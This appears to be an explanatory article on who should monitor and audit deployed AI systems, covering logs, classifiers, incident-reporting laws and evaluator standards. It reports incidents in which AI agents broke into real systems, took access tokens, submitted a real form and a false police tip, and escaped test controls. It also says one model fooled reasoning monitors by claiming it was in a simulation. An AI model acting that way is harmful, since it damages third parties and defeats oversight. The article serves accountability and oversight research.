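# Independence of monitoring and evaluation bodies for deployed AI systems

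## What monitoring a deployed AI system involves, and who controls it now

An AI system is deployed once people outside its development team start to use it or feel its effects. Examples include a chatbot open to the public, a program that ranks job applicants and a coding agent working inside a bank. Monitoring means repeatedly measuring what the system does, and what it causes, from then on. The company that runs the system now does most of this measuring. It decides what to measure, owns the measurement software, keeps the records and chooses which results to release. The debate about independent monitoring is about whether someone else should hold some or all of those powers. Regulators of factories, mines and banks have had versions of the same debate for decades.

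Companies also test their models before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explains why these tests are not enough. The same input can produce different outputs, and laboratory tests leave out most of what real users do. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

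### What monitors measure, and with what

Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted what people monitor into six kinds:

- functionality (does the system still work as intended?)
- operations (is the service steady?)
- human factors (how do people and the system interact, and is the output any good?)
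- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with rules
- large-scale impacts on human wellbeing

They covered only the system and its immediate components, and left out adoption and wider economic trends. That scope is too narrow for assessing harm, because some of the people a system hurts never use it, such as an applicant rejected by a ranking program or a person whose face appears in a fake image.

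The basic tool for monitoring a deployed AI system is the log, a stored record of the system's inputs and outputs, when they occurred, and which account was used. An agent's log also records the actions it took. Logs don't show what happens outside the system. If someone asks a chatbot about overdoses and then closes the window, the log contains the conversation but not what the person did next.

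Nobody can read millions of conversations, so companies run classifiers over them. A classifier is a second model that scores each conversation for some kind of trouble, such as fraud or self-harm, and flags those that score above a threshold. Onnes (2022) points out in *Monitoring AI systems* that a monitor flags output that breaks certain expectations, which somebody outside the monitor has to supply. Whoever defines "harmful" therefore decides much of the result in advance.

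User reports, submitted through a button or a complaints address, cover problems that users notice and object to. They miss harm that the user intends, such as fraud committed with a chatbot's help. Surveys can reach people who never complain, but their results depend on what people remember and who responds. Outcome data, such as hospital admissions, fraud losses or hiring rates, come closest to what the public cares about but are the hardest to trace to one AI system.

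Different parties control these instruments. Logs, classifiers and report buttons are part of the company's product. Anyone with money can run a survey. Hospitals, banks and police forces hold most outcome data, but they rarely know which AI system, if any, contributed to an outcome.

Monitoring practices are still immature. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and a lack of standards is a recurring theme in the literature they reviewed. When another firm builds a product on a model, even the model's developer doesn't learn how people use that product unless the firm tracks usage and reports back. Sharing information is also difficult because logs contain personal data and contracts with business customers may forbid disclosure. Participants complained that monitoring of incidents (events in which a system caused harm,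 or plausibly could have) depends heavily on news coverage. Public incident databases exist, but each has its own inclusion criteria.

### Monitoring, evaluation, audit and investigation

People use the terms "monitoring", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the differences affect what an outsider would need to do each one. A company that counts its public chatbot's conversations about self-harm every month is monitoring. An evaluation is a bounded study, done before or after release, such as a two-week test of whether the chatbot will give out dangerous instructions. An audit checks whether a claim is true or a rule is being followed. If the company says that staff read every flagged conversation within a day, an auditor finds out whether they do.

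*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards set in advance. It still uses the term "internal audit" for checks by a company's own staff, and observes that the results seldom reach outsiders, who do not find such audits credible anyway. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, lists what an audit of an AI system should cover, including whether the system performs as claimed and whether the company has controls to ensure periodic monitoring. An auditor could confirm that those controls exist without measuring any harm, so a clean audit does not guarantee a good monitoring record.

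An incident investigation works backwards from one event to its causes, and the evidence can be split between parties, as a case from July 2026 shows. On 16 July Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents built on two of its own models, acting in unanticipated ways during an internal test, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Hugging Face could detect the intrusion from its own systems, but the account of whose agents had done it, and in what circumstances, came from OpenAI. The agents were under evaluation and not in ordinary use, but knowledge would be similarly divided for a deployed product.

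Writers on auditing classify auditors by their relationship to the company being audited. The first party is the company itself. A second party has a business interest in the company, as a customer does, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic system and checks its accuracy. A third party is outside the company and has no business interest in it. In practice, an audit firm usually counts as a third party even when the company chose it, pays it and can decline to rehire it.

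### Five questions about control

Because "third party" can cover so much, it helps to break independence into separate questions.

1. **Selection.** Who chooses the monitor?
2. **Pay.** Who pays it?
3. **Instrument.** Who holds whatever produces the measurement, and who can adjust it?
4. **Data.** Who has custody of the records?
5. **Publication.** Who decides what comes out, and when?

For a typical chatbot today, the answer to all five questions is the company. Other arrangements are mixed. Suppose a charity funds a group of researchers, who choose which model to study. The company grants their access to the model and can withdraw it, and they have agreed to let the company read the report before release. The group is independent in selection and pay, dependent on the company for its instrument and data, and partly independent in publication, so calling it "independent" or "captured" would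 leave out most of these details.

Arguments about conflicts of interest focus mostly on how monitoring bodies are selected and paid. The instrument they use to monitor a system deserves more attention than it gets, as a small calculation shows.

### A worked example: moving the threshold

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a month and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful conversations. The company's classifier catches 40% of them, staff confirm the flags, and the company reports 400. In general:

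reported harm = conversations × share that are harmful × share of those that the classifier catches

Now the company raises the score a conversation needs before the classifier flags it. The classifier catches 20% of the 1,000 harmful conversations that month, so the company reports 200. Reported harm has halved, but the actual number of harmful conversations hasn't changed.

Someone could have changed the threshold in good faith. Classifiers also flag harmless conversations, and there are nearly 10 million of those. If the old threshold wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 of them, staff were reading about 1,400 flagged conversations a month to find the 400 that mattered. If the new one wrongly flags 1 in 100,000, they read about 300 to find 200, and the share of flags that turn out to be real rises from 29% to 67%. An engineer could defend the change as an improvement because it may use staff time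 better, but the series can no longer be used to measure harm.

An outsider who sees only that the number of flagged conversations fell from 400 to 200 cannot tell why. Usage might have halved, users might have become better behaved, or the classifier might have become less sensitive. Publishing the total number of conversations would show whether usage had changed. Telling the other two explanations apart requires a back-check, a second measurement by another party, and some ways of doing one cost much more than others.

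The obvious method is to read a random sample of all conversations, flagged or not, but this is slow when only 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A sample of 100,000 would contain about ten harmful conversations, and chance could easily make that six or fourteen. A steady estimate requires a sample of about a million. Planting test cases takes far fewer conversations. If the classifier is given 100 conversations already known to be harmful, before and after the change, it will catch about 40 and then about 20, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, planted cases may not resemble what real users write. The simplest check requires no new measurement. If the company has kept each conversation's score, anyone with access to the scores can apply the old threshold to the new month and get back to roughly 400.

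Each of these checks requires something the company holds. Reading a sample requires access to users' conversations, which raises privacy problems. Planting cases requires access only to the classifier. Reapplying the old threshold requires the stored scores and knowing that the threshold changed, which the company may not have published. A monitor that the company neither chose nor paid, but that received only the monthly totals, would honestly report the fall from 400 to 200 without being able to run any of these checks.

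### What the law requires of companies now

Legal duties to report AI incidents are recent. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had adopted them for general-purpose systems as of July 2025. California has since done so, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the European and American laws, reporting starts with the company's own monitoring.

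The EU's AI Act places its main monitoring duty on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as well as safety components of regulated products. Article 72, reproduced as adopted in Springlex's *Article 72* (2024), requires the provider to set up a monitoring system to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, so that the provider can judge whether its own system still complies. The data may come from businesses that use the system or from other sources.

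Under the original Act, the European Commission would have imposed a common template for the monitoring plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, removed that power. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The stated benefit is that providers can tailor monitoring to their own organisation. However, outsiders may not be able to compare different providers' figures.

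Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules in the country where the incident happened. The provider must also investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. As a safeguard for outside investigators, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The article does not require anyone to publish the report.

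It is hard to say when these duties take effect in practice. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the requirements on those systems, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Because Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a policy tracker, treats them as applicable since 2 August 2026, at least for AI in some regulated products. But the amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. It is therefore difficult to name a system to which the duties apply in practice in December 2026.

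The system for receiving reports is also incomplete. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers the July amendments, found that only a handful of member states had notified the Commission of their contact points. The final guidance on Article 73, due in August 2025, had still not appeared.

A separate reporting duty under Article 55 already applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the timetable, with an update every four weeks until the company resolves the incident and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under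 the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The July amendments also gave the AI Office wider powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can order access to a system, require the company to preserve data, inspect premises and appoint outside experts. Officials could use these powers to run any of the checks in the threshold example, but they would first have to suspect that a check was worth making. The company still does the day-to-day measuring.

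California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, roughly the largest and most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, a report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Sidley's copy of the bill shows that members of the public can also report through the office, so the state has at least one source that no developer controls. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

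Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These are due every three months, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The public gets a safety framework and a transparency report for each new model. The framework must describe the developer's incident response system, according to Brookings, but the developer designs that system.

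New York's RAISE Act covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They too will have to write and publish their own safety frameworks and report their own critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in "New York RAISE Act" in November 2026.

| Law | Who reports | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
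| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours |

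These reporting duties concern single, severe events. They do not require a company to report a monthly rate of harmful conversations, like the one in the threshold example, so a company that publishes such a figure generally does so by choice.

The deadlines also depend on what the company knows. Under Article 73 the clock starts when the provider, or the business using the system, becomes aware of the incident, and in California it starts on discovery. A developer whose classifier misses 80% of harmful conversations will learn of fewer incidents, and so have fewer to report, than one whose classifier misses 60%, while still meeting every deadline. Article 72 partly addresses this by requiring providers to look for problems actively, but it lets them decide how thoroughly. California forbids developers to lie about catastrophic risks, but a developer can comply with that rule by accurately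 reporting what a weak monitoring tool detected.

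## The case for monitoring by the company itself

A company can search its own logs without negotiating access or handing over anyone's private data. On 23 July 2026, for example, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stopped tests of its models' hacking abilities and began reviewing the records of past ones. The next day it found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, and it notified the victims on 27 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 test runs, Fortune (2026) reported. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed anything, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), and might never have found out without Anthropic's logs.

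The criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) that a company's own inspectors know its operations better than a visiting official does and can inspect more of them. As a safeguard, he proposed requiring these inspectors to tell the regulator whenever management overruled them.

### Knowledge, speed and secrecy

Some questions about an AI system require experiments on the system itself. In one of the July cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's staff restarted it from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July Anthropic had described the incidents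 as closer to operational failures. Its own experiments led it to a less flattering explanation in September, when it attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

A company can also act while something is going wrong, which an outside body that receives a file every month cannot do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

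These arguments support some kinds of company control better than others. Blocking an action in real time requires an instrument inside the company's systems, but a regulator could specify how sensitive that instrument must be. Experiments on a model require access to it, which a company can grant to outsiders. Neither requirement is a reason to let the company decide what the public learns.

Confidentiality is one argument for having the company do its own monitoring. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) omits the names of most of the organisations affected, both at their request and to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. It gives less detail about each case for the same reason. This is sensible, since a full account of how Claude ran commands on a university's server could help somebody else do it. But this only justifies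 keeping details from the public, and a regulator could receive them in confidence.

### How privacy-preserving usage analysis works

Logs of ordinary use contain medical worries, business plans and much else that users wouldn't want a stranger to read. Anthropic's answer is Clio, a system that uses AI models to summarise conversations in bulk so that staff need not read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

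1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and records features such as what the user asked for, under instructions to omit private information. Ordinary code records simpler features, such as the number of turns.
2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into groups around a set of central points.
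3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few.
4. A model looks at sample conversations from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again omitting private details.
5. Another model scores each summary for privacy, from 1 for one that contains names or other direct identifiers to 5 for one with only general details. The system removes groups that fail.
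6. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which staff can browse as a map.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio sorted 94% of them into the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private data in the final summaries. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense does not justify a company's failure to monitor.

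Staff also used Clio for safety work. They found a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines, a pattern that no single conversation would have revealed. They also used it to find where their existing classifiers flagged too much or too little.

Anthropic has used Clio since February 2025 for its Economic Index, which matches conversations to work tasks in a US government database of occupations. OpenAI took a similar approach for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), using models to sort messages from consumer accounts into categories so the researchers didn't have to read them.

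### What an outsider cannot check in the results

Readers of Clio's published results see titles, summaries and percentages based on conversations that Anthropic chose. The 2024 results left out business customers and everyone who used Claude through its API, which other firms use to build products on the model, so harm in those products would not appear in them.

The 94% accuracy figure is hard to apply to real conversations, because it was measured on artificial ones whose topics Anthropic knew in advance. Checking how accurately real conversations were sorted would require reading a sample of them, which the privacy design is meant to avoid. An outsider could run the published method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but that would test the method and not Anthropic's figures.

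Rare harms are a bigger problem. At the rate in the threshold example, a run on 100,000 conversations would include about ten harmful ones. If they formed their own group, a minimum size of 50 would remove it. If k-means put them into a larger, harmless group, the summary probably wouldn't mention them. A run on a million conversations would include about 100, which would meet the minimum as one group but not as three groups of 33. So readers can't conclude that a harm isn't happening because it's missing from the published results. Company staff can at least lower the minimum or search for the harm directly.

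Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that competition gives AI companies a reason to withhold usage data even when releasing it would serve the public interest.

### What companies have disclosed about themselves

Anthropic's October report is good evidence that a company will publish embarrassing findings. In one case, a research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form instead, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In another, Claude took access tokens from the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the map's server directly for data that normally cost money. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but cut off live internet access for all its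 internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards worked.

The report also covered a false tip to the police. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, which was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Only Anthropic could have known that a machine had written the tip. The police were unaware of it until Anthropic told them, and then found it in their records, marked as spam, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

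However, The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic didn't find the tip until 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Under a rule like California's, where the deadline runs from discovery, the 72 days would not count, and the nine would fall within the 15 that the state normally allows. The spam filter kept the tip from investigators, but Anthropic's monitoring found it too late to limit the damage.

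The July review had a similar weakness. Anthropic had searched only the test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and missed a set that also had access. It found those runs in August, while assembling files for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no further cases as serious as the four.

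So the logs had held evidence of a break-in for about seven months. Anthropic began looking after a rival's disclosure, and found the fourth case while preparing to show its files to an outsider. It also tested some newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, on the three original cases. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. Anthropic published all of this itself, which is better evidence of its candour than of its ability to detect problems.

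Most of these events happened in tests or internal use, where customers' privacy was not at stake. They are weaker evidence of how well a company monitors its customers' use of a product, since those logs are more sensitive and the company may not see the harm.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Legal liability is supposed to give companies a reason to monitor properly and report truthfully. A lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 may test this. The suit, brought under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*,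 OpenAI's own account is that it learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, from Hugging Face.

Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. That number came from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The state says it can't judge the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

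OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general's office. In September OpenAI had also adopted a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", as Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* notes, but the company wrote that policy itself and can change it.

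The suit gives companies mixed incentives. They now have more reason to avoid false assurances about their monitoring. But the most damaging number in the case came from the defendant, and a company that had looked less carefully would have had a smaller number to report. The possible cost is also hard to predict. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found one violation per incident, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000 for 80 incidents, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more.

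### Selective measurement and disclosure

The main objection to company monitoring is that a company can mislead readers without publishing anything false, by choosing where to look and which results to release. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an AI expert interviewed by Reuters suspects leading developers have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. Readers of company reports cannot rule out that suspicion.

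Defenders of company monitoring can reply that the law could set the reporting format. Owners of US power plants run their own emission monitors, but to government specifications. Similar rules for AI could require a company to report how many records it holds, how many it searched, which kinds it left out, and the dates on which each incident happened, came to light and reached the victim. A company that changes a classifier's threshold could also be required to report one month's figures under both settings, which would expose the false improvement in the threshold example. Anthropic already publishes some of this information voluntarily.

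But a form wouldn't have revealed Anthropic's mistake in July, because the company would have reported in good faith that the missing test runs had no internet access. Penalties for false reports don't apply to a company that doesn't know its report is false either, so the law would also need to require a reasonable search.

For deliberate concealment, the deterrent depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company an amount D in lawsuits and lost business, and that hiding it costs D plus a fine F, but only if someone finds out, which happens with probability p. A company that cares only about money will disclose if:

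D < p × (D + F), which is the same as D < pF / (1 − p)

The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million. If a company faces that fine and a 5% chance of discovery, disclosure saves it money on average only if disclosing costs less than about $53,000. At a 50% chance, that threshold rises to $1 million. Larger fines and the extra loss of trust when a cover-up fails strengthen the incentive to disclose, but their effect still depends on the chance of discovery. If nobody outside the company can see the logs, that chance depends on whistleblowers, victims who notice something, and investigators who can compel answers.

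The US government has started to demand disclosure, and companies are giving more outsiders access. After Anthropic's incidents, leaders of the White House's AI task force said that notifying the government and fixing the problem were "not optional", according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The week California sued, OpenAI announced agreements giving four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

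## The case for private evaluators working under agreed terms

Companies have more reason to disclose incidents when outsiders could find them anyway. Private evaluators, which specialise in testing AI systems and checking companies' safety practices, could find such incidents. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue against publishing all the relevant information, because much of it, such as how a company guards its models against theft, is rightly confidential and takes an expert to interpret. They also doubt that governments alone have the expertise, staff and speed to check it. Companies already show their accounts to financial auditors and let hired testers attack their networks, under contracts that protect their secrets. Brundage and colleagues want similar arrangements for AI safety.

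But AI companies have more bargaining power in those contracts. Evaluation is mostly voluntary, agreements are usually separate and confidential, and an evaluator who upsets a company may not get access to its next model. In September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that there are no uniform rules for such work, which leaves evaluators in an unequal relationship with the companies they assess.

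Supporters of private evaluation want to settle the terms before testing starts. Their proposals include a voluntary standard written by evaluators, audits graded by how much the auditor can see, and verification organisations licensed by the government.

### AEF-1, a standard written by evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations. Its founding members include METR, the think tank RAND and the nonprofit Transluce, which chairs it. On 4 December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, "a standard and checklist" (Transluce, *Governance*) of minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. METR staff contributed to it, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists its subjects as independence, access and transparency.

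Under AEF-1, a company must not control the organisation or finances of the evaluator assessing its system. The evaluator's pay must not depend on the findings, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage and colleagues also cite the standard for the principle that evaluators should choose their own methods, including what to measure, how to draw out the behaviour in question and what counts as a failure, even though a company might prefer them to confirm tests it has already picked. Reports should state who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the company placed on access and publication.

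The checklist turns these conditions into questions for the evaluator to answer in print. An evaluator who had received only a company's monthly totals, for instance, would have to report that limit. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access.

METR used the checklist for at least two reports in 2026, and by then it was working under better terms. Shortly before AEF-1 appeared, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max model and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four companies had the right to approve that report, although they could still remove confidential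 details. This shows that an evaluator can win such terms, though the timing doesn't prove that AEF-1 caused the change.

### Gaps in the AEF-1 checklist

Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's members, by then twelve, have close ties to the AI industry and to a small circle of donors. People involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1. On 3 December, Bak-Coleman published a scathing review of AEF-1, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

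One complaint concerns evaluators who recently worked for a company they assess, or may soon join it. The checklist includes the question of whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman points to both kinds of case at METR. One of the people who assessed Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with it about a job, and a contributor to the Frontier Risk Report had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies the report covered.

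AEF-1 as a whole is stricter than that question. Section 2.4 contains a general condition that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which obviously covers a possible job at the company under evaluation. In the Anthropic case, readers could learn about the job talks from the disclosures section of METR's own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. METR also has a policy of disclosing any conflict that it hasn't mitigated. The OpenAI case is more awkward, since according to Bak-Coleman the contributor's former job doesn't appear in the report's checklist. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant, and the forum could easily close this gap by putting the same period into its question.

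Rival companies are a second gap. Section 2.2 bars control by "the system provider", meaning the company whose system is under evaluation, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaching that section. Section 2.4(3) requires the evaluator to disclose a rival's shareholding as a conflict, but the shareholding doesn't disqualify the evaluator. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an outside assessor in November 2026 and in which Anthropic had invested in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart-disease guidelines are stricter about such ties. A panel member with a link to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the link affects. The AI Evaluator Forum has since gone further than AEF-1. Its open letter of September 2026,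 *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, rules out ownership or governance by frontier AI companies in general, which would cover rivals, though perhaps not a small stake.

Bak-Coleman also invents a case in which the conflicts of interest involve family. The founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father, who also invested in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. None of the checklist's specific questions would identify these conflicts, and the general condition would do so only if the founder chose to apply it to himself.

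The objection about future access is the hardest to answer. An evaluator who wants to see the next model has a reason to judge this one leniently, and disclosure doesn't help much when nearly every evaluator has the same incentive. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this pressure even though they support private auditing. METR was unusually frank about how it worked in practice. To preserve good relations, METR let companies leave the exercise silently before they approved any of their confidential information for publication, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew silently.

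A contract could reduce the pressure on an evaluator by guaranteeing access to the next few models whatever it finds. But someone would have to enforce that guarantee if the company wanted to back out, and a small nonprofit would struggle to sue OpenAI.

Brundage and colleagues defend looser rules by pointing to the shortage of experts. They estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on safety evaluation of the most capable models. Many experts own shares in AI companies, and excluding all of them might leave too few people to do the work. The shortage is a reason to let some conflicted experts take part, but not to leave questions off a checklist, which is easy to lengthen.

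### Four levels of assurance

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions, but two evaluations could meet them and still differ greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Higher levels require more access, more time and fewer assumptions about the company's honesty.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Example of a conclusion it could support | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
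| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system, mostly through its API | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Any intentional concealment; systems the company didn't mention | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the inner workings of key systems, with internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure for this product | Sophisticated fraud; problems in anything the auditor didn't sample | $1 million or more |
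| AAL-3, high | Several years of full access to all models, with authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring tools themselves; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

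In practice, the levels differ in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts the company's written statements, and Brundage and colleagues concede that this wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields. At AAL-2 the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests to see whether they give the same results, and checks that the model under audit is the one the public uses. At AAL-3 everything the company does is in scope by default. AAL-4 is meant to convince a reader who assumes the company is cheating, and might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

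These levels matter for monitoring because an audit describes a system at one time, and companies change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and one of their examples is a company relaxing a filter threshold. An AAL-1 auditor might find in March that the classifier catches 40% of harmful conversations. If the company moved the threshold in April, the finding would be wrong, but the report would still be in circulation. An AAL-2 auditor makes some continuing checks and might notice the change. At AAL-3, automated monitoring would check for such changes, and a significant one would automatically downgrade the certificate.

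Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither level is designed to catch a company deliberately hiding something. AAL-2 might also have missed the test runs that Anthropic overlooked in July 2026, because an auditor sampling from the company's list of relevant runs would not have seen them. AAL-3 and AAL-4, the levels at which private auditors could rely on evidence instead of trust, were not feasible when the proposal came out in January 2026. The proposal estimated that AAL-3 would become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were uncertain and depended on heavy investment starting soon.

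More access also won't settle how to interpret test results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about settings other than the ones tested. Brundage and colleagues note that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for auditing frontier AI.

### Disclosure, cooling-off and auditor shopping

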